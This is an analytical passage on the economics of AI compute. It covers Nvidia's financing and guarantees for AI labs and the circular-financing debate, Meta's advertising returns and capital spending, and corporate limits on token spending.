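The most ambitious part of Nvidia's financing effort relies on outside money. Nvidia has formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms, which are meant to raise more than $500 billion for the labs' infrastructure. At $60 billion per gigawatt for a complete data center, $500 billion would build about 8 gigawatts. It would pay for the equipment alone in about 12 gigawatts, which matches OpenAI's existing and planned commitments. Kress expected long-term investors to provide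 the money at "relatively attractive rates", but raising it will take years.

Kress expected a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 business to come from supported labs. That quarter was about $175 billion under the August forecast and is about $185 billion under the November one. She said the remaining chips would go to customers that have investment-grade credit or are backed by a company that does. But Nvidia depends on the labs for more than a quarter of its business, because many of those creditworthy customers are cloud companies that rent the chips to the same labs. OpenAI alone made up about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January.

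Nvidia's promises grew more slowly in the following quarter. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), in *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'*, reports that Nvidia's maximum exposure on guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, while its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion. Kress said Nvidia would look very closely at whether the companies and their business plans were sound.

### The circular-financing objection

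Investors had begun to worry before the companies signed anything. When reports of the $250 billion guarantee appeared in July, Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) also mentioned reported talks about financing $350 billion of chips for OpenAI. It described such deals as exchanges in which one company buys, the other invests, and "everything's fine unless one of us has a problem", in which case both have one. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, raised the concern that demand for the chips is artificial, and asked whether the investment or the revenue came first.

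A simple example shows the concern. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia equipment. At a 75% gross margin, the equipment costs Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, though the $10 billion was its own money and it has $2.5 billion less cash than before. If the lab prospers, Nvidia has bought a valuable stake for only $2.5 billion. If the lab fails, Nvidia has to write off $10 billion of shares, perhaps years after the reported revenue led investors to pay a high price for Nvidia's own stock.

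A guarantee raises a more serious version of the problem, even though it involves no such round trip of cash. Lenders put up the money because Nvidia has promised to cover some of their losses. The lab orders chips, Nvidia's revenue rises, and the increase looks like proof of demand to the next lender. If the lab's sales then disappoint, Nvidia loses money on its shares in the lab and its guarantees at the same time, and it also loses a large customer. Other labs would probably be in trouble in the same year. Nvidia would still have its own purchase commitments, which iNews24 puts at $390 billion for supply and production capacity, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier.

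On this view, sales to labs that Nvidia supports are weak evidence of whether compute pays for itself. A critic would take Kress's remark about the labs outgrowing their credit to mean that lenders have looked at the labs' finances and declined to take the risk without Nvidia.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia raised the question in its post on the Ohio deal and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true if all goes well. But OpenAI says it will pay from revenue, cash flow and capital raised from investors, and Nvidia is one of its investors, so some of the rent money could come from Nvidia.

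In her defense on the call, Kress cited the labs' soaring usage and said she also expected excellent returns on Nvidia's shares in them. The evidence for demand is strong. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years, and Anthropic's customers spent $17 billion in one quarter, and people who pay for a chatbot or a coding agent are not part of any circular financing.

The sums invested are also too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was about $362 billion. Even if labs had spent all of the nearly $50 billion on Nvidia orders within that year, those orders would have made up less than 14% of the total, and labs also spend money on staff and other companies' chips. The objection is much stronger for the coming year's $175 billion or more of supported business.

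Nvidia's second defense is that outside investors and lenders judge each deal on its merits. Kress said this about the revenue guarantees for neoclouds, but the platforms with the six financial firms depend on the same idea. I find it only partly convincing. A lender with a guarantee from Nvidia has to judge whether Nvidia will be able to pay, which is much easier to judge than whether OpenAI will. The lender still has reason to examine any losses the guarantee doesn't cover, and Apollo or Blackstone would not knowingly fund a project that loses money. But we can infer less about the lab from their approval when Nvidia agrees to absorb more of the loss.

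Nvidia also argues that it can find another tenant if OpenAI leaves. This argument is stronger for a site with its own power supply than for chips, because land and grid connections will probably still be useful in 15 years, after several generations of GPUs have been replaced. But replacing OpenAI at 4.25 gigawatts would mean finding another customer as large as Anthropic is now, or dozens of smaller ones, all willing to use only Nvidia's equipment. For comparison, all the neoclouds together expected to have 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and Anthropic was probably paying for no more than about 4 in the third quarter. Finding such tenants may be quite feasible if the market has grown several times over by 2030, but it would be very hard in a slump, when OpenAI would be most likely to leave.

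### What would settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the share of OpenAI's rent that its customers cover. At its 2025 ratio of $10.5 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would bring in $126 billion a year. By the earlier estimates, the same capacity would cost between $112 billion and $173 billion a year if it were all Vera Rubin, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff. Doubling or tripling its compute at a constant ratio, as it did in the past, would therefore leave it dependent on investors. To cover its costs itself, it has to earn considerably more from each gigawatt. Anthropic's results suggest that this is possible. Huang predicted in August that two of the labs Nvidia had invested in would soon go public, and if OpenAI is one of them, its prospectus should show how close its revenue is to covering its costs.

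The interest rates that labs would pay without Nvidia's backing would be nearly as informative. If labs can borrow at a few percentage points above Amazon's rate, Nvidia's support mostly just speeds up construction. If lenders demand the 16% or more that CoreWeave's bondholders were demanding in November, much of the construction depends on Nvidia's promise. The terms of the $500 billion platforms matter for the same reason. If the six firms invest long-term money with no protection from Nvidia, their investment would be independent evidence of confidence in the labs, and stronger evidence than any statement from Nvidia's executives.

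While the shortage lasts, Nvidia's support for one lab mainly changes who receives the equipment. Critics would have a much stronger case if the shortage ended and the supported share of the business then rose from a quarter toward a half. In the October quarter, Nvidia's guarantees grew more slowly than its revenue, by 9% compared with 20%.

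## Companies that use AI computing in their own business

Most of the money that labs pay cloud providers, and that cloud providers pay Nvidia, must eventually come from people and companies that use tokens rather than resell them. Investors and lenders can cover a shortfall for a few years, but they expect to get their money back. Businesses that use tokens need a financial return, unlike people who subscribe to a chatbot for pleasure.

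The lower a business's margin, the more it has to sell to cover the cost of its tokens. Suppose a retailer spends $1 million on tokens and keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. It needs $4 million of new sales to break even, while a software company with the same token bill that keeps 80 cents needs $1.25 million. Either company could also break even by saving $1 million on other costs.

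By the earlier estimate, hyperscalers would need about $155 billion of new yearly revenue if half of their 2027 spending went to computing that they rent out. To pay that bill, the businesses renting it would have to sell $310 billion more a year, if they keep 50 cents of each added dollar of sales, or save $155 billion a year.

### How Meta turns computing into advertising revenue

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, buys GPUs on the scale of a large cloud company but earns nearly all its money from advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the September quarter.

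AI can raise that revenue in two ways. Models that choose posts and videos can keep people in the apps longer, so they see more ads. Other models choose which ad to show each person, and a better choice produces more sales from the same number of ads. Suppose an advertiser makes $20 on each sale before paying for ads, and 1,000 showings of its ad lead to one sale. It can bid up to $20 for those showings without losing money. If a better model raises sales by 15%, the same showings are worth $23 to the advertiser, and Meta gets part of the extra $3 because advertisers compete for them.

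Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, reported gains of about this size in July. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), improved models increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by 15.7%. Li did not describe the comparison behind these figures, but Meta can measure such effects well because it can test a new model on a random sample of its users.

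Other gains she reported were much smaller. An early pilot on Instagram raised one kind of conversion by 1%, and the largest single improvement yet to how Meta ranks Reels, its short videos, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. But Meta sells about $250 billion of advertising a year at the September quarter's rate, so even a 1% increase would add $2.5 billion a year. Few other companies could earn as much from such a small improvement.

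The growth in advertising revenue is an upper limit on what AI contributed. In the September quarter, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more per ad, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth. Li had attributed the previous quarter's price increase partly to better-performing ads, but also to a stronger economy and exchange rates. Some of the growth may also be money that advertisers moved from other media.

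### Meta's profit and cash

Meta (2026) published its September results on October 21. The table also includes capital expenditure and free cash flow from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and the June figures from Li's presentation.

| $ billion | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.7 | 42.0 | 51.6 |
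| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Most of the fall in operating income came from a settlement of about $10 billion with state attorneys general over young users' safety, not from AI spending. Without the settlement, Gerut reports, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% more than a year earlier.

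Even so, profit grew less than half as fast as revenue. Leaving out the settlement, Meta's quarterly costs rose by about $11 billion while its revenue rose by $13.4 billion, so it kept about 18 cents of each added dollar of revenue, compared with 40 cents of the average dollar a year earlier. Equipment explains only part of this. In July Li also blamed higher pay, legal costs, and tokens that Meta buys from other AI companies.

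Meta's profit does not yet reflect the full cost of its newest equipment. Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. If it splits its spending between short-lived equipment and buildings as assumed earlier for Alphabet, $140 billion of purchases will add about $5.7 billion to quarterly depreciation once everything is running. That is about 25% of the $22.9 billion.

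At 24 cents per dollar, the same purchases must bring in about $34 billion of new yearly revenue to cover their cost. Judging by the September quarter, Meta's revenue rose by $53 billion a year, so AI would have to account for nearly two-thirds of the growth. This is possible, and outside analysts such as Sharma and Kyal (2026) also credit AI with improving Meta's engagement and ad targeting. But nobody outside the company can check, because Meta does not publish what its advertising would have earned on the old equipment.

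Meta also uses much of its computing for work other than choosing ads. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told analysts that a substantial amount goes to training models so that Meta can be a leading lab. Everything Meta sells besides advertising, including subscriptions, paid messages and smart glasses, brought in only about $1.5 billion in the September quarter. There is a good case for Meta's advertising models, but justifying its frontier models still depends on products that earn little or do not exist yet.

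Advertising revenue no longer covers all of this spending as it occurs. Meta announced on October 26 that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock, about two-thirds of a year's capital expenditure, to finance AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). In July it had announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas.

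### Renting out the computing instead

Meta could also earn money from its chips the way Amazon does. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from July 1 that Meta was building a cloud business, though its plans could still change. Meta's shares rose more than 10% that day. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell 10.8% and 12.4%, because Meta is an important customer of both and would become their competitor.

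Zuckerberg confirmed a week later that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). Meta's shares rose 15% that week (Dina, 2026, *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word*). Investors evidently liked the idea, perhaps because they can value rent from outside customers more easily than an improvement in Reels.

On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta was receiving many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He did not give the premium or name the bidders. If the offers are as good as he says, they are strong evidence that compute is scarce. They would also make Meta's investment less risky, because it could rent out equipment that its own products do not need. The offers also set a minimum return for Meta's own use of the chips. If another company would pay $5 an hour for a GPU, Meta would earn more by renting it out than by using it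 for an advertising model that adds $4 an hour to profit.

Zuckerberg argued that selling "intelligence" built on the compute would keep earning a much higher margin than selling the compute directly, and that selling all the compute for a short-term profit would be foolish. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while considering selling some. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand".

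This answer is consistent with a shortage but does not show whether Meta's own projects are the best use of scarce chips. When Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which new business would first show investors a material, measurable return, Zuckerberg said he expected meaningful growth in all of them. Until Meta publishes revenue for those products, investors have to take the higher margin on trust. The premium bidders offer would shrink if many companies began renting out spare capacity at once.

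### Trading firms, drug makers and car makers

In August, Nvidia cited a wider group of users as evidence that demand extends beyond the technology industry. According to its transcript, Nvidia sold $8 billion of on-premises equipment, which customers install on their own sites, to the car industry over twelve months, and $7 billion to finance, manufacturing and health care combined.

These purchases total $15 billion, about 5% of Nvidia's revenue over the same four quarters. The companies also rent GPUs and buy tokens, so their full spending on AI is higher. Nvidia's sales depend much more on clouds and labs than on companies that install the equipment for their own use.

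Kress said that Jane Street and Hudson River Trading were using Nvidia-powered AI factories to accelerate quantitative trading, in which computer models decide what to buy and sell. Such firms can gain a lot from slightly better predictions. For example, a hypothetical firm that trades $20 billion a day and earns 0.01% of it makes $2 million a day. If better models raised the margin to 0.011%, the firm would make another $200,000 a day, or $50 million over 250 trading days.

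A trading firm can also compare a new model's results with the old one's within weeks, so it probably has good reason when it buys more equipment. But Kress gave no figures for the firms' profits. Some of the gain comes at the expense of other traders, and it shrinks if rivals buy the same equipment and find the same patterns.

Drug makers have to wait much longer to earn money from their computing. Bristol Myers Squibb is investing in a Vera Rubin AI factory, following Roche and Lilly. Kress said drug research timelines were shrinking "from years to months". If a company finds a good candidate two years sooner, it may sell the drug for two more years before the patent expires, which for a successful drug can be worth billions of dollars. But the candidate still has to pass clinical trials, which take years, and most candidates fail, so neither Bristol Myers Squibb nor Nvidia can yet know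 how much the new equipment will earn.

Car makers presumably use much of their $8 billion of equipment to train driver-assistance and self-driving software on recorded and simulated traffic, though Kress did not explain what they do with it. They recover the money if that software sells more cars, or if drivers pay for it separately. The $8 billion is what Nvidia received, and Kress gave no corresponding figure for the car makers' revenue.

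The only measured result among these industrial examples is Samsung Electronics' speedup of up to 20 times in computational lithography, the calculations for printing circuits onto chips. The speedup can save time and equipment, but its effect on Samsung's profit depends on how much those calculations contribute to the cost of making a chip.

Nvidia also uses AI in its own business. Kress expected its operating expenses to grow by a little over 50% in fiscal 2027, partly because of greater use of AI tools. She said these tools had already improved its engineers' productivity, but did not say by how much.

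### What studies of business users have found

Research from 2026 offers little evidence that the typical company has already profited from AI. Of two such studies, *The Innovation Tax (2026)* has the stronger design because it compares banks that adopted generative AI with banks that did not. It covers 809 US financial institutions and links their SEC filings to Federal Reserve data.

The study found that adopters were already strong performers, so comparing them directly with non-adopters would mislead. It therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which combines non-adopting banks into a weighted average whose past returns moved like the adopters' returns, then measures how far the two groups diverge after adoption. The average adopter's return on equity, or yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital, fell by 4.28 percentage points relative to that weighted average.

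The study interprets the fall as an early stage of adopting the technology, with gains to follow. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. It occurs because companies spend on training, software and reorganization before they see the benefit. The interpretation is reasonable, but the study measured only the fall, so the later gain is a forecast.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A bank with $10 billion of equity would earn $428 million less profit a year, far more than such a bank would ordinarily spend on a new kind of software. Generative AI spread through banking while American interest rates rose sharply and several banks failed. If those events hurt the adopters more than the other banks, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of the damage to AI. The study included two checks, one with a false adoption date in early 2020 and one that assigned adoption to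 banks at random, and neither produced a significant effect. Those checks make a general flaw in the method less likely, but they cannot rule out a shock that arrived at the same time as AI.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms (2026)* covers many more industries but has a weaker design. It groups large American companies by sector and by how deeply they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025, then compares their revenue per employee. Companies that had adopted more AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive rather than causal, and notes that outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. Revenue per employee also would not reflect savings on anything other than staff, or gains that companies passed on to customers through lower prices.

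Both studies mainly cover the period before agents became widespread, so they provide little evidence about the products behind Anthropic's growth in 2026. But they weaken Huang's statement that every company will need compute for revenue, because several years of adoption had not produced a clear gain for the average large company.

Individual companies report better results. Meta told investors that Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, used Meta's AI agent to handle bookings on WhatsApp. Daily bookings through WhatsApp rose 44% from a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without a person's help. But some of those customers might otherwise have booked by phone or on the website, and Meta chose the example. Comparing Movida's total bookings with those of similar branches without the agent would give a much better idea of the return.

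### Limits on token spending

By the summer of 2026, some of the heaviest users had decided they were buying too many tokens. In the spring, technology companies had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Huang said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 in tokens, and that Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use.

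Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the whole year by April. It then limited each employee's spending to $1,500 a month for each tool, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张). *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that shortly before the cap, a senior Uber executive had said AI was not producing clear productivity gains relative to its cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the other companies that capped employees' use. Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of its heaviest AI users after finding that employees were using computing power to improve their rank.

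*AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple cut the allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day. The table shows how much more useful work an employee would have to produce to justify such sums. It is based on 250 working days and an employee who costs $300,000 a year, except in the last row, which uses Huang's figure. The average for the heaviest-spending businesses comes from Landymore.

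| Spending on tokens | Per year | Extra work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limit for one tool | $18,000 | 6% |
| Apple's new daily allowance | $50,000 | 17% |
| Apple's old daily allowance | $75,000 | 25% |
| Average at the heaviest-spending businesses | $90,000 | 30% |
| Huang's $500,000 engineer | $250,000 | 50% |

The extra work has to be worth as much to the company as the work the employee already did. O'Brien quotes Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings, who warned, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." If an engineer writes 30% more code but nobody uses the extra code, the company has not recovered what it spent on tokens.

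An employer that caps its engineers' AI spending may still earn an excellent return on it. The first $50 a day may save an engineer hours, while the last $50 goes to an agent that retries a task it cannot do. In that case, it is sensible to stop paying for the last $50. But a strict cap can also prevent valuable work. 张 reports that Databricks, a data software company, sets no limit on its engineers' AI budgets.

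The leaderboards are a bigger problem for Huang's argument, because employees who used tokens to climb a ranking increased the labs' sales and the demand for GPUs without benefiting their employers. O'Brien reports that tokenmaxxing boosted revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has measured by how much, but some of the growth in early 2026 came from spending that companies soon regretted. The caps may also have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

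Companies have also cut their bills by switching models. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending each request to the cheapest suitable model. AT&T wants open models, which anyone can download and run, to handle 60% to 70% of its AI use, up from 40%. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value. Karp has an interest in saying so because Palantir expects to gain from customers who want cheaper models.

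A switch to open models hurts the labs more than the owners of GPUs, since the open models still need GPUs to run. Huang said in August that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's equipment and that he was happy with any model's success. But open models that are cheaper because they are smaller also need less computing for each task. If AT&T's bill for the same work falls by half, its suppliers share half as much money, and Nvidia benefits only if AT&T then gives AI much more work.

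### What repeat purchases show

Naveen Chhabra of Forrester advised companies to extract measurable value from AI. He also told ITPro that pressure to show a return was becoming one of the main issues for buyers, along with scarce supply and dependence on a single supplier. He gave no figures on returns, so his comments do not establish that companies are getting nothing for their money. But the studies and the spending caps support his advice to measure value, because Uber and Amazon had encouraged or allowed spending that they could not justify once they examined it.

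One reply is that companies would not keep buying more AI if it did not help them. Kress relied on this argument when she defended Nvidia's investments by pointing to the labs' rapidly growing usage. Anthropic's existing customers are mostly free to leave, but they increased their spending about ninefold in a year. They know their own business better than an economist with data on revenue per employee does, and they have probably found AI useful.

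The reply is strongest for purchases that companies make after examining their bills. Apple's lower allowance still lets an engineer spend about $50,000 a year, which suggests that Apple thinks a good deal of AI use is worthwhile. Purchases made during the tokenmaxxing months are weaker evidence, as are purchases by start-ups spending investors' money. Comparing the same customers' spending before and after a cap would show how much demand remains when managers have to justify the spending, but the labs do not publish that comparison.

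Repeat purchases also don't prove that buyers' profits have risen. If every bank uses AI to answer customers faster, each may need it to keep its customers, without any bank earning more than before. The labs and cloud providers would still collect their revenue, and customers would get better service. But each bank would have a strong reason to look for the cheapest model that kept its customers.
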